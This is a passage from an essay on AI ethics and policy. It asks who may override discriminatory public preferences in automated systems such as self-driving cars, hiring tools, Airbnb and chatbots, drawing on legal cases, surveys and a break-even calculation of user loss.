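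### Legislatures, courts and companies

Legislatures have the best claim to settle such a dispute, because voters choose their members and can remove them. Savulescu and colleagues note that a law can be legitimate in a democracy without public support if the public helped make it, for example by electing the legislators. Germany's parliament could therefore prohibit cars from using age in their decisions, whatever the surveys showed. Legislatures can also regulate private businesses. According to vLex's *Racial Discrimination*, Congress extended American anti-discrimination law to private bodies such as restaurants, which the Constitution's equal protection guarantee had not covered. But legislators need votes, so they may neglect a small or unpopular group.

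Judges can claim to apply a rule that someone with authority made earlier, but not that most people want their rulings. When the Fifth Circuit disregarded the preferences of Pan Am's passengers, it relied on a law that Congress had passed seven years before. The judges also had to give reasons, and a higher court could have reversed them. A judge's claim is weaker when the earlier law is vague. For example, a German court deciding whether jaywalking is a "personal characteristic" would find little guidance in the statute.

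A company can claim control over its product and responsibility for what the product does. A software firm can decline to build a tool that sorts people by race, just as a newspaper can turn down an advertisement. Customers who disagree can go elsewhere, if anyone sells a comparable product. That claim entitles the company to decide what it will take part in, but not to settle the question for society. The claim is especially weak against people who never chose the product, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

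Carmakers could avoid deciding by letting each owner program the car. Savulescu and colleagues reject this because owners would tend to protect their families and people like themselves. Pedestrians would then be subject to the owner's prejudices instead of the company's.

### Collective reflective equilibrium in practice

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure that gives the public a role without treating its answers as final. They adapt reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Their four-step version starts from the public's judgments and aims for a justified policy rather than a single correct theory.

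1. Screen the survey data. Researchers exclude answers that depend on passing moods, the order of the questions or irrelevant details of wording. They also check that respondents understood the issue, had time to think and represent the whole population.
2. Test the remaining preferences against several ethical theories, along with more specific principles and professional guidelines. A preference gains support from each theory that it fits. If most or all reasonable theories reject it, it drops out, however popular it is.
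3. Deliberate. Citizens' juries discuss the issue where this is practical. Policymakers then work out a policy with the help of ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and the people most affected.
4. Pass the policy to the democratic process, which makes the final decision.

As part of the screening, researchers should compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas more than 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do. This comparison may exaggerate the inconsistency, because women who would never end a pregnancy may be less likely to take the test. Even when people act against their stated views, their behaviour may not be the better guide to what they endorse.

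The second step depends on which theories the organisers include. They could choose theories popular with the public, which would help the policy's legitimacy, or those that philosophers take most seriously, which would help its justification. Savulescu and colleagues lean towards the philosophers' theories but want a balance. They also expect the policymakers to work from the public's intuitions rather than their own, which would be hard for an outsider to verify.

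### Number, sex, age and disability

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the method by applying utilitarianism, Kantianism and contractualism to preferences about whom to save. Kantians think that human dignity rules out sacrificing some people for the benefit of others. Contractualists, in the simplified version used here, ask which rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person in the dilemma they would be.

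| Preference | Kantians | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against | For | For | Should influence policy |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save the young | Against | For | Probably for | Perhaps count large differences only |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on its effect on well-being | Depends on its severity | Unresolved |

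The case for saving the larger number is the clearest. Suppose a rescuer can reach either a lifeboat with one person or a lifeboat with five. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of survival if the rescuer goes to the larger group, but only 1/2 if the rescuer tosses a coin. In a survey about intensive care, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives over one. Public opinion here helps to justify overruling the strict egalitarian who would toss the coin.

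All three theories reject favouring women, so that preference is excluded. The utilitarian verdict is open to challenge, because women live longer on average, which gives a utilitarian who counts years of life a slight reason to save them. Savulescu and colleagues could reply that small differences should not count, as they suggest for age. They would save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old, but might toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. In the intensive care survey, people usually saved the infant who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss if one infant would live to 40 and the other to 41.

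Age raises a further problem when both patients would gain the same number of years. The kidney survey could not show whether people would still favour the younger patient. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) reports that people did so in surveys about ventilators. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. Savulescu suggests that the younger person might deserve priority for having had less life so far. The philosopher John Harris would treat them equally, because on his "fair innings" view everyone has the same claim until about 70. Savulescu admits that he has no definitive argument against Harris's view.

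People in these surveys always favoured the person without a disability, even when the disability was mild. This preference might be pure prejudice, in which case the screening should exclude it. It might also rest on a factual mistake about life with a disability, like the one HHS saw in Oregon's survey. Savulescu later argued that there is a strong case for giving blind, deaf and paralysed people equal consideration, because they report similar levels of happiness once they adapt. He would not extend this to people who are permanently unconscious, and he places many disabilities in a "grey zone" between these cases.

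The method is therefore least useful in the cases where designers most need guidance. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "ready recipe" for a widespread preference that some ethical theories support and others reject. The preference for the young is one example, and the preference against disabled people may be another.

They also seem to have applied their own screening too leniently. They accepted the Moral Machine results as robust, partly because people gave similar answers to pictures and to written descriptions. But the preference for saving women almost disappeared when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, so it should have failed the first step of the screening.

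The agreement between utilitarians and contractualists is also weaker evidence than it appears. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, cites Harsanyi's result that people behind the veil will choose what a utilitarian would choose if they are equally likely to be anyone and want the highest expected well-being. Two theories that share so much of their reasoning should not count as two independent votes. Rawls, however, thought that people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off, which could lead to a different answer on disability.

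### Whether surveys should guide policy at all

Harris rejects basing such decisions on surveys. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine team. Researchers find out what the public prefers, then present those preferences as popular and as the best solution. They treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris thinks all four steps fail. A solution to a moral dilemma needs persuasive reasons, and many people clicking on one picture is not such a reason. In a letter to *Nature*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) also called the experiment "no basis for policymaking".

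This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a preference's popularity is enough to justify acting on it, but the Moral Machine team did not claim that. In its original paper, the team offered the strongest preferences as starting points for discussion, "even if they are not ultimately endorsed by policymakers". In Behavioral Scientist, it opposed turning the results directly into policy or code. It wanted experts to know what the public thinks, and perhaps to use public preferences as a tiebreaker. One of its examples was whether the number of lives at stake should matter, which the German commission had not clearly answered.

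Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) argue in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* that when every side of a trade-off is defensible, choosing one is a heavy responsibility for a small group of experts. They propose asking the public about many specific cases and using software to derive a general rule from the answers. In one of their imaginary examples, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. Under the resulting rule, the robot contacts a doctor if the refusal would cause any harm or the loss of a substantial benefit.

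Someone must decide that there is a tie before the public can break it. Awad, Anderson and colleagues call the German ban on personal features difficult to argue against, so they apparently see nothing about age for the public to settle. Savulescu considers age an open question, so whether the public has a say on it could depend on who runs the process.

Savulescu agrees with Harris that a preference needs reasons behind it, but replies that moral theory alone cannot supply the policy, because philosophers do not agree on one theory. If Harris would leave the public out, he has to explain who should decide between the theories.

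### *Palmore v. Sidoti*

American constitutional law is firmer when the majority's preference is a racial prejudice. Linda and Anthony Sidoti, both white, divorced in Florida in 1980, and Linda got custody of their three-year-old daughter, Melanie. The following year Anthony sought custody because Linda was living with a Black man, whom she married two months later. The judge found nothing wrong with either parent's devotion or home, and said the father's resentment was not enough reason to move the child. But he gave the father custody because he thought Melanie would inevitably face "social stigmatization" in a mixed-race household.

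In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It accepted that racial prejudice existed and that Melanie might suffer from it, but held that a court could not take her from her mother for that reason. Private biases might be beyond the law's reach, the Court wrote, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

The Florida judge had argued that the majority's prejudice would hurt a child, not that the majority was right, so the Supreme Court's ruling also applies to officials who discriminate to protect someone from other people's reactions. McClain (2020) quotes a Justice Department brief in *Palmore v. Sidoti*, which argued that "bowing to popular prejudice" could not justify unequal treatment, even if the aim was to protect the potential victims.

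The Court took a similar approach to disability a year later. Cleburne, Texas, required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for apartment buildings, fraternity houses or nursing homes. According to Disability Justice's *City of Cleburne v Cleburne Living Center*, the Court held that neighbours' "mere negative attitudes, or fear" did not justify the difference.

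Even a majority vote may not protect a discriminatory rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *James v. Valtierra* (1971) recounts an earlier case from Akron, Ohio, where citizens had changed the city charter to require referendum approval for laws against housing discrimination but not for other housing laws. The Court struck down the change because it placed special burdens on racial minorities. A majority that can vote down a particular law still may not make the lawmaking process harder for a minority.

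Linda Palmore won her case but never regained custody of her daughter, Melanie. According to McClain, the Supreme Court refused to let her keep Melanie during the appeal and did not order the child's return afterwards. The father had moved to Texas with Melanie, and the Florida courts eventually left the dispute to the courts there because they were reluctant to disrupt her life again. A court can reject a prejudice too late to help the person it harmed, which is a reason to keep the prejudice out of a decision-making system from the start.

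### Whether a company can borrow the argument

A company cannot rely on *Palmore* as a matter of law, because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds only governments. Justia's *Equal Protection of The Laws* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that this limit "preserves an area of individual freedom". A private employer's duty not to discriminate comes from statutes such as Title VII. But if a city used a model trained on residents' ratings to place foster children, *Palmore* would apply because the decision would be the city's.

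The moral argument behind *Palmore* applies to AI more easily than the legal one. The Florida judge turned other people's prejudice into an official decision. A company that trains a hiring model on raters' preference for men similarly turns scattered opinions into a rule for thousands of applicants. A company can reasonably refuse to do this, even where sex discrimination is legal.

*Palmore* restrained the use of power, so it gives more support to a company that withholds its help than to one that restricts what its users may say. An employer whose hiring tool won't rank applicants by sex can still do so without the tool. But when Facebook removes a video of Zwarte Piet, it prevents a user from showing the video to other people on the site.

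The justices in *Palmore* were also applying a constitutional amendment that they had not written and could not repeal, whereas a company writes its own rules and can change them. Nobody in the case doubted that society's disapproval of the marriage was racial prejudice, but people dispute whether preferring to save a child over a pensioner is a prejudice. A carmaker that simply calls this preference a bias and cites *Palmore* is assuming what it needs to show.

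### What would make a private correction more defensible

A good procedure cannot give a company the authority of a legislature, but it can make the company's power easier to check. The company should publish its rule and its reasons, including whom the rule protects and any evidence of harm. A carmaker whose cars ignore people's ages should also explain what the cars do instead, such as staying on course.

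Savulescu suggests writing such rules as decision trees, an approach he calls algorithmic bioethics. In a scheme for allocating scarce ventilators, the compulsory first stage is based on each patient's chance of survival and how long they would need the machine. Later stages can use a lottery, age or personal responsibility. Anyone who objects to using age can see where it enters the decision and propose removing it.

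A published rule may not describe what happens in practice. Savulescu reports that British doctors avoided using age to allocate ventilators because many people believed it would be unlawful. They used "frailty" instead, which he describes as a proxy for the probability, length and quality of survival. Outside reviewers therefore need access to a system's decisions as well as its rules. Savulescu and colleagues recommend collecting the choices self-driving cars make and auditing them ethically.

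People should also be able to appeal. A rejected applicant could ask whether a hiring tool had followed its own rule, or challenge the rule. Appeals about self-driving cars would have to concern the rule or come after a crash, since a pedestrian cannot appeal during one. For language models, Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of their basic constraints with an explanation, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators contest it.

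Legislatures need a practical way to reverse a company's correction. The company would have to tell them what it had done and build the system so that it could change the rule in a single country. The Dutch parliament, for instance, has a better claim than an American company to decide what Dutch people may post about their own festival.

A legislature could also use this power to demand discrimination. Kazeev and Phan discuss a similar conflict over honesty. If the law requires a model to omit information, they say the developer should comply as narrowly as it can and disclose the omission where possible. If the law requires the model to assert a falsehood and does not let it stay silent, the developer must obey or leave the market. A company required by law to make its hiring tool reject women would face the same choice. Leaving would respect the legislature's authority without making the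 company take part in the discrimination.

### Public input and company control

Even with these safeguards, the company writes the rule, chooses the reviewers and decides how much to heed them. It can also loosen its rules later, as Meta did with its hate speech policy in January 2025. A law requiring outside review would reduce this problem, but then some of the authority would come from the legislature.

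Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call for companies to involve more people instead of deliberating purely in private. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a system with the public's views from giving the public control of it. Control depends on who takes part at each stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. By this standard, Facebook's users had little control in its 2012 vote, because the company chose the proposals and could ignore the result if turnout was low.

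*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using juries to keep AI systems in line with changing public values, but warns that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule all affect whose values prevail. If the organisers make these choices without enough openness or public input, the process could appear democratic while producing an unrepresentative result. For example, leaving out the option of equal treatment could skew even a representative jury's verdict.

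*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) is more optimistic, citing Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution as evidence that rules written by the public can match or exceed a developer's in legitimacy. But the experiment's tests compared the resulting models' bias and capability, and a model can score well on both even if most people reject the company's right to set its rules.

Consultation also has to continue after a system's release, because attitudes and laws change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests regularly asking affected populations what they want, through votes or other means, and updating models accordingly. It acknowledges that balancing majority rule against protection for minorities still needs research. More frequent votes would make a company more responsive to the majority, but they would not protect disabled patients if the majority ranked them lower each time.

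Neuman considers whether a company could avoid imposing its own views by asking a language model which preferences are unfair. A model has no race, sex or income, but it has learned from the writing of people with many identities, so it might offer a "view from everywhere". But its apparent impartiality could come from the groups that dominate its training documents, or from the developer's later training. If it comes from the later training, the company would be consulting its own rules.

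Neuman proposes testing this with invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans. Researchers would describe each group's size, income, health and opportunities, and ask the model to choose a policy. They would then replace the invented names with real ones, such as Black and white, changing nothing else. If the model's choice changed, the model would be responding to the labels rather than the groups' circumstances. In another test, researchers would make a historically dominant group the poorest and check whether the model still protected the worst-off group.

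A model that passed these tests would still have no authority to decide. Neuman would use it only as an adviser and leave decisions to accountable institutions in which the affected people take part. A government cannot consult a community by asking a model what its members would say, a practice Neuman calls "technocratic ventriloquism". Nor can a company consult disabled patients by simulating them and asking the simulated patients to approve its ranking. Real patients could tell the company that the simulation was wrong, and could object to the ranking even if the simulation was accurate.

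## Whether people reject a corrected system

A carmaker could publish the rules its self-driving cars follow, let outsiders review them and answer to parliament, and people might still refuse to buy the cars. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, people who keep driving themselves stay at greater risk, and so do those around them. Removing a prejudice from the rules could therefore do more harm than leaving it in, if the change put off enough buyers.

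### The social dilemma of self-driving cars

Much of this worry goes back to *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys from 2015 with a total of 1,928 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Most of the questions were about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When they rated the most moral way to program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, since only 23 per cent of participants in the second survey would sacrifice the passenger to save one pedestrian.

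Participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. The third survey asked them to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and to rate how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that would always protect them and 19 for one that would sacrifice them both. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a rule for other people's cars, but only 33 as a rule for a car they would buy themselves.

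Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people want everyone else's car to minimise casualties, but each buyer is safer in one that doesn't. If both kinds are on sale, few people will choose the one that minimises casualties. Governments often solve such problems by requiring everyone to comply, as with vaccinations for schoolchildren. But participants disliked that solution too, and their average agreement with a legal requirement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might cause more deaths by delaying safer cars than it prevented in crashes.

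The gap is large, but it reflects only stated intentions. Participants answered just after imagining their own deaths, about a product none of them could yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that public debate had only just begun and that these attitudes might not last.

The surveys are also only an analogy for correcting a discriminatory preference, because the participants were protecting themselves and their families. A car that ignores the age and sex of pedestrians is no more dangerous to its passengers than one that favours children. A mother might want other people's cars to spare her son when he crosses the road, but buying a different car won't achieve that. Some corrections might attract buyers, since most people in Bigman and Gray's study voted for the car that ignored personal features.

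The analogy is closer when people believe a correction endangers them. For example, a homeowner who rents out a spare room may feel safer choosing guests by their appearance.

### How many users a correction can lose

Suppose that a system prevents H harms per user and that a correction would prevent C more. If N people would use the uncorrected system, it prevents N × H harms. If only a share s of them accept the corrected one, it prevents s × N × (H + C). The correction therefore reduces total harm when

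s > H / (H + C)

With the invented figures H = 10 and C = 0.5, the system can lose up to about 4.8 per cent of its users. If C were 5, it could lose up to a third. A correction is therefore easiest for users to defeat by leaving when it makes a small improvement to a very useful system.

This calculation assumes that people who leave get no protection at all. If they switch to another product that prevents R harms per user, the condition becomes

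s > (H − R) / (H + C − R)

| What people use instead | Harms it prevents per user | Users the correction can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.8% |
| A less effective product | 8 | 20% |
| A nearly equal product | 9.5 | 50% |
| An equally good uncorrected product | 10 | Any number, if some stay |

A person who goes back to driving is therefore a much greater loss than one who takes a rival's driverless taxi. Temporary losses also matter less than permanent ones. If a fifth of users stayed away for one year, the system would lose only 2 per cent of its use over ten years.

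C, the benefit of the correction, is harder to estimate than the number of people who leave. A car that ignores age may kill as many people as one that favours the young, though different people will die. In that case, if only deaths count, C is zero and the correction isn't worth losing a single user who would otherwise have been safer. If years of life count, C may be negative, because the people who die may be younger. The calculation can support this correction only if unequal treatment is itself a harm, and then someone must decide how much unequal treatment is as bad as a death.

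People who see equal treatment as a right reject the whole calculation. With the figures above, a designer would go ahead if 3 per cent of users threatened to leave, but give in if 10 per cent did. A pensioner's claim to equal treatment would depend on how many other users threatened to leave. Judge Higginbotham rejected similar reasoning when he refused to let Southwest's profits justify hiring only women. On the rights-based view, the carmaker has a duty not to discriminate, and people who refuse its cars are responsible for what they do instead.

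That position is easier to hold when few people refuse the corrected system. If refusals led to thousands of deaths, many of the victims would be pedestrians and passengers who had never objected to the correction. A defender of equal treatment could accept overriding that right in such an extreme case without treating every lost customer as a reason to override it.

### Airbnb's measures against discrimination by hosts

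Since 2016, Airbnb, the home-rental platform, has required hosts and guests to promise to treat each other without bias, whatever their race, religion, disability, sex or age. Airbnb's *Elevating our commitment to non-discrimination and human rights* reports that the company had banned more than 1.5 million users for declining to make this promise.

This is close to a count of people who rejected a correction, but some may have declined for other reasons, such as not wanting to deal with another form. The company did not give its total number of users, so the share who declined can't be calculated. It had 4 million hosts at the time, and Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports over 5 million. The platform evidently kept growing with the promise in place, though it might have grown faster without it. Airbnb's *Nondiscrimination Policy*, last updated in March 2026, still requires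 the promise.

In October 2018 Airbnb began hiding guests' profile photos until the host had accepted the booking. Zhu and Yasami (2021), in *A photo is worth a thousand words*, collected 1,211 posts on Airbnb's community forum about the change. Hosts wrote most often about their homes, and many feared for their safety. A parent of three did not want to rent a room to "a faceless stranger". Others worried that the person at the door might not be the one who had booked. Some hosts said they might replace their own portraits with pictures of animals or plants.

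Zhu and Yasami suggested that hosts might move their listings to other platforms, but they did not count how many did. Hosts who post about a new rule are also probably less happy with it than hosts who don't.

*Racial discrimination in online booking* (2024) used the policy change as a natural experiment and found that hosts discriminated against ethnic-minority guests at the booking stage. Many hosts insisted that they only wanted to know who they were letting in, and that may be true of them.

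According to Airbnb, hiding the photos narrowed the gap between Black and white guests' success in booking by only about a fifth, or less than half a percentage point. Later changes required less of hosts. The company made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which confirms a stay without the host's approval, and displayed pending requests more prominently so that hosts left fewer unanswered. The table shows how often guests in the United States succeeded in booking. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbnb inferred their race from first names and profile photos.

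| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black guests | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White guests | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The gap in booking failure rates between Black and white guests nearly halved from 2021 to 2023, partly because bookings failed less often for everyone. The relative disparity shrank much less. A Black guest's booking was about 46 per cent more likely to fail than a white guest's in 2021 (8.6 ÷ 5.9 = 1.46) and about 37 per cent more likely in 2023 (5.2 ÷ 3.8 = 1.37).

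Airbnb attributes only part of the improvement to its own changes. The figures also leave out hosts who quit. If many prejudiced hosts had left, the success rate for Black guests would probably have risen, and the loss of hosts would have looked like progress. Even so, Airbnb's experience suggests that the corrections users resent most are not always the most effective.

A correction can also hurt the people it should help without driving anyone away. In *Small Pictures, Big Biases*, Montorsi studied another change from October 2018, when Airbnb made profile pictures smaller. The difference in occupancy rates between Black and white hosts grew by about four percentage points. Montorsi argues that guests could no longer see reassuring details in the pictures and relied more on skin colour. Research on Airbnb's redesigns has had mixed results, so a company would need to test its own change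 before assuming that showing less information reduces prejudice.

### Airlines and dating apps

Pan Am asked passengers whom they preferred, but not whether they would stop flying if the airline hired men. Ticket sales after the 1971 ruling would not fully show this, because passengers who disliked stewards could not avoid them by switching to another American airline. Even if sales held up, Pan Am might have lost customers if it had hired men when its competitors did not.

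Dating apps made a similar change voluntarily. In June 2020, the gay dating apps Grindr, Scruff and Jack'd announced that they would stop letting users filter profiles by ethnicity, according to HuffPost Canada. Some users had demanded this, so the apps may not have been going against a majority. Inverse reported later that month that Grindr had released five updates without removing the filter. Monash Lens' *Grindr is deleting its 'ethnicity filter'* called the removal symbolic but a step in the right direction.

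These accounts date from around the time of the announcements, which is too early to show whether anyone left. There are two reasons to expect that few did. Three competing apps announced the change within about a week, so unhappy users had fewer places to go. Users could also still act on a racial preference by ignoring people, though removing the filter made this harder. That limits both the risk of losing users and how much discrimination the change can prevent.

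### What people want from driverless taxis

Driverless taxis spread to more American cities in 2025 and 2026, but most people have never used one. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Seventy-one per cent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among people who had ridden in one, 40 per cent were extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

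Riding in a driverless taxi may reassure people, but those who were already comfortable with the idea were also more likely to try one. Comparing cities partly avoids this problem, since residents don't decide where the taxis operate. In *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, Kothari reports more acceptance in cities served by the driverless taxi company Waymo. But the company may have started in places where people already liked new technology. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, most of the 1,280 residents surveyed still doubted that the taxis were safe, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

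Crash ethics does not appear among the main reasons people give for their reluctance to use self-driving cars. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners. Their leading concerns were personal safety (60 per cent), how the car handles emergencies (58 per cent) and how it copes with conditions such as bad weather and heavy traffic (51 per cent). Trust also depended on the errand, as 54 per cent had high trust in a self-driving car to collect food, but only 31 per cent did for transporting children.

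Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that people in Britain fear job losses most. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73 per cent of Britons were uneasy about the cars, the highest of the eight.

Crash ethics could still matter to some of these people. A person who fears that a car might sacrifice its passenger could describe this as a worry about personal safety or emergencies. Surveys can also miss a concern because they have no question about it. JD Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study*, for instance, covers perceptions of safety, ease of use, reliability, and comfort and trust, but does not list the choice of victims as a separate subject.

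Passengers have little opportunity to react to a rule about age or sex, because a car that follows it behaves like any other on almost every trip. They are more likely to learn about the rule from the news. Bonnefon and colleagues expected that crashes involving such choices would be very rare but would influence public decisions too much because of their emotional force. A carmaker might therefore lose few customers over the rule until one of its cars killed a child and spared a pensioner. The surveys from 2026 can't show how people would react then.

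### Switching to a more permissive chatbot

Switching chatbots is much easier than switching cars, and users notice a refusal immediately. Kazeev and Phan predict in *Position* that people will abandon an assistant that scolds them for requesting a sales pitch and use one that doesn't. Kazeev and Phan would therefore accept an assistant with imperfect integrity, as long as its standards remained higher than those of the society around it. It would write the pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and developers would tighten the standard over time. Similarly, an assistant that won't shortlist applicants by sex could help with the rest of the hiring process without lecturing the user.

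They also consider the more pessimistic possibility that the market will select against any firm standard. People already choose media designed to hold their attention, despite the harms. Kazeev and Phan again point to developers' work against flattery, and add that technology can change what people expect. Neither argument relies on figures for how many users switch. The complaints about Gemini's historical pictures show that users notice a clumsy correction, but not that they stop using the product because of it.

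Users can abandon a corrected system for some tasks only. An employer could ask a permissive chatbot for one discriminatory shortlist and keep using the corrected system for everything else. The corrected system's developer would lose almost no business, but the correction would prevent less discrimination than one would expect from the system's number of users.

A company's interests can also differ from the public's. If a user switches to an equally good competitor, total harm does not increase in the break-even calculation, but the company still loses a customer. Competition can therefore push a company to drop a correction that is worth keeping.

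A rule that binds every supplier removes this pressure, as the European ban on pricing by sex did for insurers. International services are harder to cover because users may be able to use a supplier in a country without the rule.

Even a rule without such gaps cannot make people use the product. The law in the last of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys would have applied to every self-driving car, and participants still said they would be much less likely to buy one under it, since they could keep driving themselves. An employer can also give up a hiring tool and sort applications by hand. But where the law forbids sex discrimination in hiring, it applies to him with or without the tool.
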